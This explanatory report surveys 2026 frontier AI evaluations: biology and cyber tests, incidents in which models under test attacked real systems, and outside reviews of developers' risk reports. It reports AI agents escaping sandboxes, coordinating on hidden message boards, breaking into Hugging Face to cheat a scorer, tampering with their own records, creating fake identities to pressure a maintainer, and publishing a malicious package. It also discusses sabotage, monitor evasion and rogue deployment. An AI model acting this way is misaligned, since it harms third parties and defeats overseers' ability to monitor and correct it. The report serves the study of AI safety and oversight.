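There were some signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Pooling the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

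The AI group's difficulties help explain why the benefit was so small. Participants could get good step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in the cloning task the models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group became less convinced that the models were helping as the trial went on.

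### Why the biology results disagree

By spring 2026 a model could outscore every virologist who had taken the VCT, but in 2025 novices with AI were no more likely to finish the laboratory work than novices without it. Both findings can be true because the tasks differ. A VCT question gives the model a clear account of the problem and a list of statements that includes the right ones. A novice in the laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, recognise a good answer and carry it out by hand. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

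Researchers can study part of this gap without a laboratory by having novices answer the questions with a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which ten people without scientific backgrounds spent two months on written tests, and 47 with technical backgrounds attempted coding tasks. This design tests whether novices can get a correct answer from a model and recognise it, but not whether they could act on it.

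The laboratory trial is the most realistic of these methods, but it does not show that AI is harmless. So few people finished that AI could have more than doubled the completion rate, or cut it to a quarter, without the trial detecting it. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The participants also worked alone for fixed hours and used models that are now more than a year old. The trial did not examine help for experts, which worried SecureBio more with GPT-5.5.

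OpenAI treats its recent models as High in biology because they exceed the threshold on three of its four relevant question sets, though it acknowledges that further laboratory studies could change that conclusion. The High rating is a reasonable precaution. A low score on a good question set would be fairly strong evidence that a model couldn't guide a novice, but a high score shows only that lack of knowledge is no longer the obstacle. Laboratory automation could reduce the remaining obstacle, which is largely practical skill. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a new test by Sequitur Research that measures how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. So far the test uses a simulated laboratory and harmless stand-in organisms.

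### Capture-the-flag tasks and simulated networks

Cyber testers can get closer to the harmful act. In a capture-the-flag task, they hide a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system that has a weakness. The agent proves it has broken in by returning the flag, which a program can check. The format can test many skills, including attacking websites, breaking weak encryption and finding flaws in a program without its source code.

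Many of these tasks have become too easy for newer models. OpenAI replaced an easier set with 63 challenges that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on them, and OpenAI retired the set before assessing Astra. One of the new tests, SRE-Bench, has 262 problems built from privately developed programs, so the answers shouldn't be in the training data. In the first SRE-Bench results OpenAI reported, Astra solved 99.2% of the problems when given four attempts at each.

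Capture-the-flag tasks also tend to isolate one skill, whereas a real intruder has to combine many while moving through a network. UK AISI tests this on cyber ranges, one of which, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI reports that Sol completed it in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Equally capable models would differ by at least this much about 7% of the time, so the result suggests an improvement but doesn't establish one. Sol never finished a second range with stronger defences, including anti-virus software on every machine, though it reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts.

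From these results, UK AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small business networks with weak security, if someone directed it to and it already had a foothold inside. The ranges had no active defenders and were much smaller and simpler than most companies' networks, so the judgement could overstate the risk to a well-defended target. It could also understate what a well-funded attacker could do with Sol, because a larger token budget might have raised the scores.

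### Attacks on real products

Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. The agent receives an objective, such as gaining access to certain data, and has to work out how to achieve it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Sol had solved 19 of 197 in Irregular's previous assessment, so results are comparable only within the same version of the test.

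| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular assigns the difficulty levels in advance, but both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The failure on Elite challenges is therefore less informative than it looks, especially as there were only seven.

Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which Irregular is reporting to the affected companies and projects. Some would be less useful to a criminal than they sound. For example, one attack on a browser's JavaScript engine worked with the content sandbox disabled, but an attacker would normally need a second flaw to get past the sandbox. Irregular ran the tests without access to the public internet, which was sensible because agents in some other cyber tests have reached real systems.

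Irregular also measures evasion, the ability to avoid detection. Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, although Astra averaged 59% on long attack scenarios, up from Sol's 27%. Limited ability to avoid detection is more of an obstacle to an attacker who needs to stay hidden for weeks than to one who wants to break into many poorly defended systems quickly and doesn't mind losing some of them.

Safeguards seem weaker in cybersecurity than in biology. On difficult test cases for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biological material but 80.6% of the high-risk cyber material. UK AISI's experts also found a broad bypass of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. One likely reason is that defenders and attackers make similar requests, so a filter strict enough to stop every attack would also block much legitimate security work.

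Success on a test is also closer to real harm in cybersecurity. A criminal could use a working attack on a current product the same day, while someone with a correct answer about virology would still need months of laboratory work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models as Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology and chemistry, which is consistent with this difference.

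## Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several developers and testers discovered that AI models taking cybersecurity tests had attacked real computers whose owners had no part in the tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within a month, Anthropic, Irregular and UK AISI reported cases of their own. The models were running without the filters that normally block hacking.

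### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, the test in which models attack known software flaws to retrieve a secret string. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, but all could install software through the same internal service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found that they could leave messages for each other in this service and reach the internet through previously unknown flaws in it.

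Many of the agents were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, the same day that agents gained control of one of the company's research clusters.

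OpenAI had missed earlier chances to step in. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were passing messages, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day. The monitoring had worked at least once, but the people who saw the result did not realize how serious it was.

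### What METR found

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the agents had behaved. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. The team could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

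About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret string for any task. But they had read that ExploitGym checks whether a solution used the intended flaw, and they expected to be caught. Hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they later broke into Hugging Face, largely hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the strings they already had.

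OpenAI (2026) had said in its first statement, on 21 July, that the models were looking for the test's solutions. To examine this, METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for roughly 60%, and finding solutions or attempts for roughly 30%. METR had little time to check these labels, and the two motives overlap. The exact split is therefore less reliable than the conclusion that nearly all the agents wanted to cheat the test.

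The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched for agents that considered alerting a human and found at most six, none of which went on to do so.

The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than METR's account of what the agents were thinking. No team could have read so much material in six days, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to review it. Sol made errors that METR did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Some agents had also tampered with their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found commands that an agent had disguised as something else. These were small, obvious trials of tampering, but METR could not rule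 out subtler ones.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July. METR therefore did not examine the May message boards, the later break-in at OpenAI or the quality of the company's response. The only account of the decision not to stop the run on 27 June is OpenAI's.

### Internet access left open on purpose

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. The institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

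In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake identities to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm. OpenAI (2026) describes Sol's part as less serious. Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view, opened accounts with outside services and put attack code on a public server, but the set-up did not work.

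UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because the institute had no system for watching this test as it ran.

The software developer Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled filters. His criticism of the set-up is fair, but it explains how the agent could reach real people better than why it tried to deceive them. UK AISI points to a mistake in the instructions for some runs, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still misbehaved. UK AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

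### Internet access left open by mistake

Irregular meant to keep its tests off the internet, and the models' instructions said they had no access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. In one test of OpenAI's models, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The model mistook the site for part of the exercise, broke in through a basic weakness and operated the site using login details it found.

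Irregular's environment led to similar incidents with Anthropic's models. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and described three incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026):

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the company's systems were real, but it carried on.
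- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

In July Anthropic judged these incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had generally written that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind and attributed them partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Anthropic (2026) reports experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did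 not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In July Anthropic had stressed that its newest model, the research model, stopped of its own accord. But when researchers restarted that model in the same experiments, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Anthropic also missed a group of transcripts in its first review. In August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* reports that a Meta model also reached outside systems during a test by Irregular.

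### Different causes, shared conditions

| Test | How agents reached the internet | How the incident came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | They broke through the isolation | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI's own alert came eight days after it began |
| UK AISI's simulated networks | The institute left access open on purpose | A security alert, three days after the behaviour began |
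| Irregular's tests of Claude models | A mistake left access open | Anthropic's review of old transcripts; the earliest case was about seven months old |
| Irregular's test of OpenAI models | The same kind of mistake | Irregular informed OpenAI on 29 July |

Testers can prevent incidents like Irregular's by checking the connection before each test, and incidents like UK AISI's by allowing internet access only for tests that need it. Incidents like OpenAI's are harder to prevent, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about.

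In most of these incidents, at least some agents could not complete their task as intended, or believed they could not. None of the testers had live monitoring that could have stopped the agents in time. Clearer instructions might have helped in some cases. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. But in ExploitGym, hundreds of agents ignored an instruction to use only the intended flaw.

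### Pauses and new rules

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Irregular paused the affected tests, and UK AISI and OpenAI halted theirs when they discovered the incidents. By 31 August Anthropic had resumed its internal and external cyber tests under new rules, which it set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

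The rules apply to any organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Tests should have no internet access by default. Before starting, testers should have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, and should confirm that each task has a solution. A live monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds. The instructions should tell the model not to use the internet, instead of asserting that it has no access. At Irregular that assertion was false, and it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

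UK AISI made similar changes, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* announces a white paper on running cyber tests securely. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in a test. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule should make an alert like the one on 27 June much harder to dismiss.

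OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's monitors that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably, but one that reads Mythos 5's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the internet was simulated. Both companies ran these checks knowing what had happened, so the monitors may do worse on an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

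### What incidents can reveal

On the message board, the agents in ExploitGym divided up the work, took assignments from coordinators and developed a way to sign messages so that others could not impersonate them. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. ExploitGym was not designed to measure how agents organise themselves, and a test that scores each agent separately would not detect this behaviour.

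Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, partly because the company had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since added one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst. In September Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of its incidents, initially over eight weeks.

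Incident reports can't show how often a model would behave this way. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 0.004%. UK AISI found 10 among 122, or about 8%, which is nearly 2,000 times as high. The tests differed in their tasks, models and internet access, so neither figure is a general rate or applies to ordinary use. The runs also weren't independent of each other. Later agents at UK AISI reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board, so for estimating a rate they are closer to one event than to 700.

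### Realism and containment

Realistic cyber tests need many of the conditions that make them hazardous. If testers leave the safeguards on, they learn less about the underlying model, and if they cut off the internet, they remove tools a real attacker would have. OpenAI found after the incident that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. That is reassuring for ordinary use, but testers would have learned much less under those conditions about how the model behaves without them.

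Irregular's later tests of GPT-6 Astra, run without public internet access, showed that stronger isolation is a sensible compromise. But a model good at finding unknown flaws may find one in its own sandbox. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee containment, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

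Testers can also recreate an incident in a simulation. When Anthropic did this with the PyPI case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic therefore can't tell how often they would have refrained from such actions on the real internet, and testing that directly would mean connecting them to it.

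## Outside reviews of developers' own risk reports

A developer has to argue from test scores and incident reports to an estimate of risk, and since 2025 Anthropic has published such arguments as risk reports. An outside organisation that reviews a risk report reads the argument, asks for the evidence behind it and judges whether the conclusion follows. It runs few or no tests of its own.

Readers can't check a developer's risk report for themselves because some of the evidence is secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some is withheld because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, because it is commercially sensitive. A reviewer who has seen this material can at least tell the public whether it supports the company's claims.

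### How a review works

METR and Anthropic worked out the procedure in 2025 on a pilot report about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team received a draft on 20 August, including the passages Anthropic planned to remove before publication. The team also received a critique by an internal Anthropic team and could question staff in a shared Slack channel. METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" similar to the one OpenAI had completed for GPT-5. In it, METR asked Anthropic to confirm, for example, that it had not trained the model to hide a relevant ability, and that METR could see the model's full reasoning rather than a summary. METR asked for more detail on five points and published its verdict on 28 October.

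Anthropic first answered one of those five questions by saying that its training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning traces. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report's argument.

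METR rates each major claim in three ways. "Adequacy of information" covers whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly or has left gaps that it could easily fill. "Analytical rigor" covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer's confidence matches the evidence. METR then states whether it agrees with the claim, taking into account evidence from outside the report, so it can accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. It grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't overturn the report's main conclusion, while a critical one would probably change METR's mind about that conclusion.

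### The 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, escaping from the company's control or sabotaging decisions inside a major government. Three claims about Opus 4 supported the conclusion in every case: it was unreliable on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

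METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought the second claim proved less than Anthropic supposed. A model might have to write out its reasoning to plan complicated sabotage, but it might be able to conceal a motive or recognise a test without doing so, because training could make both automatic. Anthropic's alignment tests would then be less reliable.

METR also questioned some of the evidence that Anthropic would catch a misaligned model. Anthropic had tested its auditing methods on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave, and the auditors had found the problem. METR found this unconvincing because the planted behaviours were so common and easy to trigger. It still thought serious hidden misalignment was unlikely, largely because of its experience with earlier models and because Opus 4 was not very capable.

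### Claude Opus 4.6

The argument from limited capability gets weaker with each new model, and METR was more critical in its next review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic again reported a very low but not negligible risk. METR agreed with that assessment but raised two major objections.

The first concerned the model's alignment tests, which relied heavily on artificial scenarios that Opus 4.6 could probably recognise. Anthropic had not studied in depth how this recognition affected the model's behaviour. The tests had also missed some mild misbehaviour, so METR suspected that they could have missed something worse. While measuring Opus 4.6's time horizon, METR had found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had used different software and detection methods for the two models.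 METR rated itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

METR said it was more confident in its verdict because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against blatant misbehaviour, but weaker evidence against sabotage, which a competent model would try to conceal. Developers also don't have this kind of evidence yet when they decide whether to release a model.

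Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Anthropic also disclosed privately that one experiment, which tested whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

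### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied even more on the same survey. It argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on asking staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

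METR noted in its review of the sabotage report that two employees had initially said this was already possible and three had said it was likely. Anthropic went back to those five, and four changed their answers. The fifth never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. Anthropic did not question the other 11 again, so the follow-up could only make the result look safer.

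The survey would have been weak evidence even if all 16 had said no the first time. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who saw a 40% chance would have chosen the same answer as someone who saw a 0.1% chance, and a 40% chance would not support a claim of very low risk. The wording may also have influenced the answers, since one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an option for chances below 1%.

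METR's own research gave it another reason for doubt. In a randomised trial in early 2025, it asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The trial is good evidence that people misjudge how AI affects their work, but the developers in it overestimated AI, whereas the worry about Anthropic's survey is that employees underestimated it. The survey's coarse answer options and selective follow-up are therefore stronger reasons than the trial to discount it.

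The 19% figure is also out of date. By February 2026, METR had new data suggesting that more recent models did speed developers up materially, but its study, the best alternative it had to unreliable staff estimates, could no longer measure the effect reliably either. Some developers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they expected AI to make that work faster. The study therefore missed some of the cases in which AI would have helped most. Many developers were also running agents on several tasks at once, so the time each task took had become a poor measure of their output.

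METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. The company had argued only that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people just chose the direction.

METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR said it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. Its other evidence included its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that the model had been public for months without any credible report of it automating a relevant field.

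On 27 April METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would correct the count of survey answers and describe the software improvements as "modest", as the survey had. METR removed one significant and one minor issue from this version but kept the same verdict. The corrections made Anthropic's report more accurate but added no evidence that the model was safe, so the number of issues left in a final review is a poor guide to risk. METR recommends that people read the original version.

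### The August 2026 report

By August, Anthropic was addressing partial automation directly. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for Anthropic's products and systems. Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

A doubling matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if automation by AI is a plausible cause.

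In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the report, which was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate of the speed-up was just under two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

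No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the outcome depends on how a company treats uncertainty. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra once it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. By that standard, a plausible crossing of the threshold would have been enough reason for Anthropic to act. METR published its verdict on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it concerned, which is a long time to wait for confirmation of an early warning. That week Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, writing personally rather than for METR, thought Anthropic had already met it, based on METR's October study of research speed at the company.

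METR examines some sections in more depth than others. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version of it, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". The review of the research section also drew on extensive private data, so METR's opinion of that section should carry more weight.

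### Advice on OpenAI's worst-case tests

METR reviewed an experiment for OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models while it was still under way, so METR's advice could change the evidence as well as the argument.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as an attacker could. The company rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused, then trained it further in biology and hacking. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

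METR (2025) and other reviewers read an early draft, a description of the training data and records of a trial run on a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI set a narrow scope. It wanted recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not consider whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
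|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

METR marked six of these as urgent and judged that OpenAI had implemented five and partly addressed the sixth. OpenAI was much more willing to improve its existing tests than to add new ones, perhaps because of the short deadline.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so this one could determine whether a model counted as High. METR advised OpenAI to train gpt-oss on material more like ProtocolQA. OpenAI had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them. The retrained model still did worse than experts. This result is more convincing than any the original plan could have produced, because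 OpenAI had trained the model specifically to overcome this weakness. The retrained model beat o3 on only one of the four biology tests, by one point, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

OpenAI rejected some of the reviewers' advice. Reviewers suggested dropping ProtocolQA because it measures real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because none of its other tests provided the same signal. OpenAI also declined to give the model several attempts at every test and count the best result, because it expected little benefit from rerunning everything. The first decision seems right, but the second is harder to defend in a study of the worst case, since an attacker could make as many attempts as their budget allowed.

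OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for a High rating. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but shared neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. METR could therefore help improve the tests, but could not check whether the thresholds were sensible. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was publishing indicative thresholds for its biology tests.

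### Dependence on honest answers

These reviews work only if the developer answers in good faith. In the 2025 pilot, METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, it had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models. Those estimates helped to show that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap in capability. METR tried to check the assurance checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also asked whether any employees had blown the whistle about the report, and had to rely on Anthropic's word that it had received no relevant complaints.

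These checks are good at exposing honest mistakes, as when METR's question led Anthropic to correct its answer about training pressure. They would not stop a developer determined to game them. The developer could leave out an awkward document or choose which employees to make available, and a reviewer with no independent access to its records would be unlikely to notice.

An honest developer can also make claims too vague to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can verify or falsify. METR similarly complained that the Opus 4.6 report contained few testable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. If Anthropic had named tasks it expected Opus 4.6 to fail, METR could have run them and taken less on trust.

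## Assessments of whole companies

Most outside testing takes place around a model's release. This timing makes sense for misuse, since criminals can't use a model until they have access to it. It is less suited to the danger that a model acts against its developer's wishes, because developers use their most capable models internally first. Staff may have relied on a model for weeks before a pre-release tester sees it. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a policy commentary, adds that the agents developers use internally have broad permissions and work on the research and infrastructure behind the next generation of models.

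The Hugging Face break-in shows how much a release test can miss. Nearly all the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, so even a perfect test of GPT-5.6 Sol would have covered few of them.

Risk also depends on what a company does with a model. An agent that can start jobs on thousands of chips while nobody reads its reasoning is more dangerous than the same agent in a closely watched sandbox. A company can give its agents more permissions without changing the model, and no release test would detect that change.

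In November 2025, METR announced that it would assess each developer "as an entity" at regular intervals and combine the results into public reports on whether the industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its AI systems (METR, 2025). It planned to use real-world impacts, tests of the most advanced models, information from the companies and extrapolation. Extrapolation matters more in a company assessment than in a release test, because the company may finish a much better model the week after the assessment ends.

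### The Frontier Risk Report

METR first tried this approach in a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and published the results in May. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning traces. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public information could be published, and then wrote a single report on all four.

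METR wanted to know whether the agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates by itself and no human knows about it or has approved it. It also asked how well such a deployment would survive if the company tried to find it or shut it down. METR organised the evidence as a detective might, by means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found under each:

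| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what harmful actions could agents take? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and company accounts of how staff used agents | Agents could finish some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent |
| Motive: might they attempt such actions? | Incidents from system cards, company reports and METR's own tests, plus information about training | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, but METR knew of no egregious bid for long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
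| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed? | Information about model designs and monitoring, and tests of models without written reasoning | Models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring it was likely to work, but the companies' monitoring varied in quality |

The open-ended challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed versions of this task that would take a person weeks.

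The agents did best on tasks where they could easily check their progress. An agent rebuilding a program can run its version, find out what is wrong and try again. An agent hiding from a security team gets much less feedback, and it may not get another attempt if it misjudges what the team will notice. A rogue deployment would require mostly software skill to launch and mostly stealth to keep hidden.

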